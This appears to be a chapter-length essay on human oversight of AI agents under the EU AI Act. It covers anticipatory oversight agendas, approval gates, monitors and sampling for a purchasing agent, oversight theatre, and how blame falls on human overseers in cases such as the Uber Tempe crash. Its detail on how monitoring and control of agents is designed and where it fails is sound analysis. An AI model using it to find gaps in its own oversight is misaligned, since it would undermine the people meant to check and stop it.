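A person's role already brings duties with it, so nobody has to start from scratch. For example, a head of purchasing has to follow food safety law and the company's rules on gifts from suppliers, whether or not she has thought about the agent. Baum and colleagues see this as both helpful and dangerous, since people forget to write down what seems obvious to them.

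Baum and colleagues want the agenda to state reasons and the exceptions to them, which a flat list of rules would omit. For example, "prefer local bakeries" should be overridden if the bakery cannot deliver 300 rolls before breakfast, but not if a wholesaler is two cents cheaper. The rule "local bakeries only" would fail in the first case, and "lowest price" would fail in the second. An agent that knows why the preference exists is more likely to handle both, though Baum and colleagues also cite evidence that language models struggle to identify what is morally relevant in messy situations.

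In their account, inspection can show the head of purchasing an expectation she never wrote down, such as her wish to keep the bakeries in business. It can also reveal cases where the agent had to choose between two aims that the agenda did not rank, and it gives other people, including the bakers, a chance to object. Short reviews at the end of a day feed into longer ones that look for patterns. A new owner or a new type of hotel would require a more thorough rewrite of the agenda.

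The software must let the person doing this work write down reasons in a usable form, compare what the agent did with the agenda, and change the agenda quickly enough for the change to take effect before the next inspection. Baum and colleagues remark that a system fails if it produces a million justifications that no human can read, even if each one is correct.

The oversight that Baum and colleagues describe can fail at four points. The head of purchasing may write a poor agenda, the software may turn a good one into something cruder, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may inspect the results. She would be at fault for a poor agenda and usually for a failure to inspect the results, while the other two failures would mostly be the provider's fault. Baum and colleagues separately argue that she must answer for harm within her role even when nobody was at fault.

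They conclude from this that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for a high-risk agent and current technology cannot support it, the firm should postpone using the agent. They suspect that current agents do not meet their conditions. They present their conclusion about postponement as a moral one and leave open whether ignoring it would also breach Article 14.

The account also fits companies less well than individuals. Its standard case is one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues exclude, pending further work, cases where several people share oversight or an institution gives the instructions. The hotel chain is such an institution. Its finance director wants low prices, its hotel managers want fast delivery, and its head of purchasing wants reliable suppliers. The chain has to decide who settles such conflicts before anybody can write the agenda.

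### Whether the agenda satisfies Article 14

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". This seems to fit poorly with a design in which much of the oversight work comes before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues agree that oversight in this sense happens at runtime, but they argue that an agent's run has its own phases, the first of which is when a person sets the task and its conditions. Writing the agenda would then be part of the system's use.

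This argument works better for revisions than for the first agenda. The Act refers to a period of use, and an agent that a firm runs all year is in use all year, including the hours between tasks. If the firm launches an agent in January and changes its agenda in March after reading the logs, a person has overseen it while it was in use. An agenda written in December, before the launch, looks more like preparation. If preparation counted, most of the provider's design work could also count, and the reference to a period of use would be redundant.

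Article 14(4) is harder to satisfy. It requires that overseers be able to override the system's output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system. Baum and colleagues argue that the agenda's conditions for calling a person lead to exactly this kind of intervention. But those conditions cover only situations that somebody anticipated, so overseers must also be able to look at a run and halt it when they notice something strange and no condition has been met.

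An agenda can therefore be part of compliance with Article 14 but cannot replace the ability to monitor the agent and stop it. Baum and colleagues make a similar claim, calling anticipatory oversight a complement to intervention. The rule that oversight must match the system's risks also supports their position, since a firm might need less live supervision for an agent that only prepares drafts than for one that decides on benefits.

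Their comparison with the rest of Article 14(4) is uneven. Being able to check the agent's record against the agenda fits point (a), on monitoring and detecting anomalies, reasonably well. They link being able to write an agenda in terms of reasons to point (c), on interpreting the system's output correctly, but this fit is looser because a clear agenda does not by itself explain why the agent chose a particular supplier. They match nothing to point (b), on automation bias, which is an important omission because a person who reads hundreds of plausible justifications from an agent may well start to believe them.

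Because Article 14 binds providers, Baum and colleagues suggest that a deployer's duty to write the agenda could fall under Article 26. They leave open whether writing an agenda could be a substantial modification that turns the deployer into a provider. In most cases it probably would not be, because the Act's definition covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and a provider that includes a place to write an agenda has presumably planned for customers to use it. An agenda that gave the agent a new job could be a substantial modification.

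### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to anticipatory oversight. The documents it produces, such as agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions, can create an appearance of control even if nobody controls the agent. A firm can use them as "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. Baum and colleagues cite research in which human involvement legitimised decisions that the people taking part had not really controlled.

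They do not claim to have solved this, but they argue that their conditions make the illusion easier to identify, because an agenda with real reasons looks different from a form with ticked boxes, and comparing patterns with that agenda looks different from filing logs. Someone who examines both closely can see the difference, but a regulator who sees only the documents may find it hard to tell them apart, particularly if the firm had a language model write them.

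Revisions to the agent's agenda are probably better evidence of oversight. The hotel chain's agent places about 146,000 orders a year. If nobody has changed its agenda in that time, either the first version was very good or nobody is reading the results. The regulator could ask to see three changes and the orders that prompted them.

Real inspection takes time, and Baum and colleagues say firms must treat that time as non-negotiable. Setting rules in advance may also have made Yan's participants less attentive, and writing an agenda could do the same to a head of purchasing when the agent asks her something. Yan did not test whether revising the rules would have restored their attention.

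### All the designs on one agent

The hotel chain could combine a gate at €10,000, the limits on suppliers and repeated orders, a monitor that refers about eight orders a day, and a daily sample of 20 orders. Each design would deal with a different kind of mistake. Together they would take about five hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day, compared with nearly 67 hours to check all 400 orders.

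| What goes wrong | What deals with it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends new bank details | The agent cannot change the supplier register | The fraudster may deceive the clerk instead |
| The agent keeps ordering the same towels | The limit on repeated orders | Up to three orders |
| The agent chooses the wrong €30,000 carpet | The approval gate | The buyer may approve it by habit |
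| A supplier raises prices by 1% a month | The comparison with the previous year | Several months of overpayment |
| Small bakeries lose out to a wholesaler | Totals for each type of supplier at the monthly review | Weeks of lost trade for the bakeries |

The person who does this work should not be the buyer whose bonus depends on cheap purchases, for the same reason that trading firms need a monitor who is independent of the trader. The chain would also need someone to do it at weekends, when hotels still order food. A smaller firm could save time by cutting the daily sample to five orders, but at a 1% error rate it would need about 60 days to be 95% sure of finding at least one error.

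The chain should expect to adjust the approval thresholds. If buyers reject one in five of the large orders, the agent is not ready for the €10,000 threshold, which should drop to €1,000 until the agent improves. If buyers reject none of the agent's own orders in six months and also catch the faulty orders planted to test them, the chain has some grounds for raising the threshold. Without the planted orders, six months of approvals would be equally consistent with a reliable agent and with a buyer who has stopped reading the orders.

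## When the overseer is blamed for what the agent did

When a buyer approves an agent's faulty order, the log records her name, whether or not she had a real chance to notice the fault. If the order causes serious harm, her employer, the newspapers and the courts may all look first at her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in accidents with older machines in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019).

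### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody planned it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

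The control room at Three Mile Island had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had known about a clogging problem for weeks and kept the reactor running. Yet two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

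The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

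Elish's point about certification also applies to AI agents. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. An agent's supplier could shift blame to the overseer in the same way by writing in its instructions that a person must confirm every rejection. Each wrong rejection would then look like that person's failure to confirm properly.

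The person closest to an accident does not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error caused the overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned.

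When an agent causes harm gradually, such as through months of unfair refusals, investigators may have time to find the software fault, as they did after the Therac-25 accidents. But an overseer usually has the file on her screen, so her employer can argue that she could have checked it.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied how people, mainly in the United States, perceived blame. Her paper does not measure how often operators take the blame or cover legal liability.

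### The death in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision. The table draws on the NTSB's full report and its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

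| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had been looking away from the road |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", losing her earlier path at each change | |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle that would not cross its path | |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about one second before impact |
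| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

The car never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent braking. The car gave no alert when the delay began, so Vasquez had a fifth of a second's warning. Only Uber could change the software, and it later made the software keep a record of an object's earlier path and brake hard even when that could only soften a collision.

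Vasquez also contributed to the accident. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Police believed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was reading messages on a work phone while the show played on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). She pleaded guilty, so the dispute never went to trial.

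The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and lacked adequate ways to deal with their growing complacency. It traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. But Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* also quotes the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

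The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019). According to Fortune (2019), she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and wanted the police to investigate the driver further. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

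Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona, but only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Her lawyer argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car, and that without one "it was not a question of if but when" a crash would happen. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

Both arguments have merit. Vasquez could have braked at any time, so she had more control than the Three Mile Island operators, who had misleading instruments. It seems fair that she had to answer for looking away. But Uber relied mainly on one person's attention in an emergency, even though attention predictably lapses during long periods of watching, and nobody faced charges for that decision.

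### How people divide the blame

Experiments only partly support the idea of the moral crumple zone. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave people hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

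The combination of mistakes in Tempe is therefore the one that removes some of the blame from the machine. An overseer who approves an agent's error will often be in the same position, because the agent made the mistake and she failed to catch it. But the experiment contradicts the stronger claim that people always blame the human.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima et al., 2021) reports two experiments, with 200 participants each, about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. However, they gave humans more responsibility for what happens in future, such as the duty to prevent harm.

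Neither experiment involved an employee whom a firm had appointed to oversee its agent, and neither shows how a jury would divide the blame among a recruiter, her employer and a software supplier, particularly after seeing a log that names the recruiter on every page.

### The same result with an agent

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples names its senior recruiter as overseer and requires her to confirm every rejection. Its policy lets her stop the agent whenever she wants, but she has ten minutes a day for 60 rejection letters, and branch managers complain when posts stay empty. After a year, a newspaper discovers that the agent has marked down parents for gaps in their CVs.

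For each refusal letter, the retailer's log shows the agent's recommendation and the recruiter's approval ten seconds later. It doesn't record her request for a deputy, or the meeting at which the retailer decided that ten minutes was enough. The log may be a complete and accurate record of the agent's run, but the only human decisions in it are hers. The retailer can truthfully tell the newspaper that a trained recruiter approved every refusal.

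Notices to applicants can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft includes a sample notice telling a student whose scholarship covers only half the tuition fees that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". This is useful if the reviewer read the file, but if she spent ten seconds on it, the student will be angry at someone who barely took part in the decision.

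Even a good overseer will approve many errors. At 60 refusal letters a day, the recruiter reviews 13,200 in a year of 220 working days. If 1% are wrong, that is 132 wrong refusals. The table shows how many of these she would approve at the detection rates from the experiments with coding agents and email assistants.

| Share of errors she catches | Wrong refusals she approves in a year |
|---|---|
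| 60% | 53 |
| 39% | 81 |
| 14% | 114 |

Even at the best of these rates, she approves about one wrong refusal a week, so a single mistake is almost no evidence that she was careless. To find out, the retailer would have to compare her with other trained recruiters who had the same workload, by giving them all the same planted errors. If her colleagues also miss most of them, replacing her will not solve the problem.

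The choice of overseer can make this worse. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the person in the loop should be. She describes companies that let senior staff go and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She gives no figures for how common this is, but it would leave the overseer in a weak position, since a firm can often end a contractor's work more easily than an employee's.

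McClune also cites a report that several contractors who grade AI answers for OpenAI lost the work in September because they had used AI to do the grading. They were training a model rather than overseeing an agent, but they too had a large volume of output to judge. OpenAI had good reason to object, since it was paying for human judgement. But it is more useful for a firm in that position to ask whether the workload left enough time for that judgement.

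### What the law says about the overseer

The recruiter uses the agent under the retailer's authority, so she is not a deployer under the AI Act. The retailer would face any fine for failing to assign a competent overseer. A self-employed recruiter who used the same agent would be both the deployer and the overseer, and could be fined herself.

Elish points out that a US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and that courts have consistently upheld this. The AI Act has no such rule for overseers. Article 26(2) entitles them to authority and support, so a retailer that blames a recruiter to whom it gave ten minutes a day for oversight also draws attention to its own breach.

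But Article 26 gives the recruiter no remedy of her own, and it does not forbid the retailer from dismissing her for halting the agent in a busy week. EU law protects some people in comparable jobs. A firm may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. The Platform Work Directive requires similar protection for people who oversee automated systems at ride-hailing, delivery and similar platforms, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A retailer's overseer has neither protection. EU whistleblower rules can protect her if she reports a breach of the AI Act, but not if she only pauses an agent because its rankings look odd.

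The protection from pressure and retaliation in Colorado's August draft covers only reviewers who reconsider a decision after an appeal, not the person who monitors the agent day to day. The draft's separate ban on retaliation protects consumers who use their rights.

An overseer could still suffer personally, most likely by being dismissed. In most US states, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. European employers generally need a reason, and a year of logged approvals might give them one. The overseer's best defence would be evidence that she had too little time or had warned her manager.

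Applicants who sue will usually choose the firm, because it is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work and has more money. In many countries they can also sue the employee. The firm might then try to recover its losses from the employee. German courts limit such claims by the degree of fault, so an employee pays nothing for slight negligence but can owe the full amount for gross negligence.

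A German rule on administrative offences can also treat an employee like the owner of a business if the owner has expressly entrusted her with carrying out the owner's duties on her own responsibility. It is not clear that this rule would apply to fines under the AI Act, but an overseer should still be wary of an appointment letter that makes her "solely responsible" for the agent.

Licensed professionals have more to lose than other overseers. A physician who signs an insurer's denials without reading the files could have to answer to a licensing board for it, whatever the insurer's workload rules were.

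Criminal charges are much less likely for office work. Vasquez pleaded guilty to an offence that covers reckless conduct putting someone at risk of death or injury. The overseer of an agent that controls factory machinery could face a similar charge, but a recruiter who approves an agent's wrong rejection of an applicant normally would not. She could face a different legal problem if she certified that she had read files she never opened.

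### The worry that nobody answers

Protecting overseers from blame could leave nobody responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 to illustrate the "problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to tell what any one of them was responsible for.

Agents involve even more organisations. The retailer can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the company that trained the model, and that company can reply that it never knew about the recruitment tool. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs that nobody controlled or foresaw. A rule that requires one identifiable person to respond gives a rejected applicant some help.

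Baum and colleagues try to provide this without making the person a scapegoat. They adopt strict moral answerability, an idea that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier. Someone is answerable for a harm if others may legitimately demand her reasons for what she did. Whether she is also to blame depends on her answer.

An overseer who is blamed for what an agent did might justify it by showing that the agent acted properly. A research leader whose agent declined meetings with students could explain that those requests were less urgent than her other commitments. The overseer might instead offer an excuse, conceding that something was wrong but showing that she could not reasonably have known. She can also reply that the agent did not cause the harm, or that preventing it was not part of her role. If none of these answers works, she may deserve blame.

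"Strict" means that the overseer must answer for what the agent did even if she did nothing wrong, much as some offences in law require no intention or negligence. The people whose interests her role obliges her to protect can demand an answer even if she cannot reconstruct what the agent took into account.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, they had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody had seen before. The research leader could not have stopped it at that moment, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks, such as keeping such drafts away from the agent.

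Baum and colleagues add that holding one person responsible does not make others less responsible. If a badly written agenda and a faulty control both contributed to a harm, the person who wrote the agenda and the software provider are each fully answerable for it. Baum and colleagues treat who must pay compensation as a separate question.

Kiener's reply to Shoemaker is convincing for someone who chooses an agent, sets its limits and decides how much time to spend checking it. The recruiter did none of this. The head of personnel bought the agent, and the retailer set the ten minutes for checking it. They had most of the opportunities to take precautions, so by the same reasoning they owe most of the answers. Baum and colleagues partly recognise the problem when they note that an employer's rules may determine what a person can write into the agent's agenda.

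In practice, it is also hard to separate answering for a decision from being blamed for it. If the recruiter explains to an angry applicant why she approved his rejection, his lawyer can use her explanation. She also has less experience with such conversations than the retailer's legal department. The retailer should therefore answer to outsiders in its own name, and the recruiter should explain internally what she saw and did.

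### When naming an overseer is fair

It is fair to name someone as overseer if she has a realistic chance of preventing the kind of harm for which she will have to answer. For the recruiter, this would require at least the following:

- **Time.** The retailer limits her caseload to what she can read. At five minutes per file and three hours a day, she can check 36 files. The agent must hold the other 24 letters until someone has time for them.
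- **Information.** She sees the CV and the reasons for the recommendation, and gets an alert as soon as the software detects a problem. Colorado's August draft also wants developers to explain, where appropriate, how to find the main factors behind an output.
- **Power to stop.** She can halt the agent without asking anyone, and a false alarm does not count against her.
- **Tested ability.** The retailer knows from planted errors roughly how many mistakes a trained person catches in this job, and judges her against that figure.
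- **A right to refuse.** She can decline the role, or give it up if the workload grows, without losing her job.
- **A named superior.** A senior manager answers for buying the agent, setting its limits and deciding how many people check its work.
- **A record of conditions.** The log includes her caseload and any request for help that the retailer turned down.

The right to refuse will meet the most resistance, since employers can usually assign work within a job description. A firm might also fear that nobody will volunteer. But if several competent recruiters decline because they could not do the job properly, the firm learns of an important problem with its agent before any applicant does. For a high-risk system, it would then have to improve the conditions or do without the agent.

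These conditions do not excuse every failure by an overseer. A recruiter who has 36 files a day, good information and a working stop function but still approves letters unread should answer for it, and the log would be fair evidence against her. Vasquez had the power to stop the car, but Uber gave her almost no warning and had no adequate safeguard against a driver who stopped paying attention. On this test, she would be responsible for looking at a phone, and Uber's managers would be responsible for relying on her never to do so.

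Small firms can meet some of the conditions more easily than large ones. In a shop with eight employees, the owner might buy the agent and oversee it herself. She would then answer for the refusals, having decided herself how much time to spend checking them.
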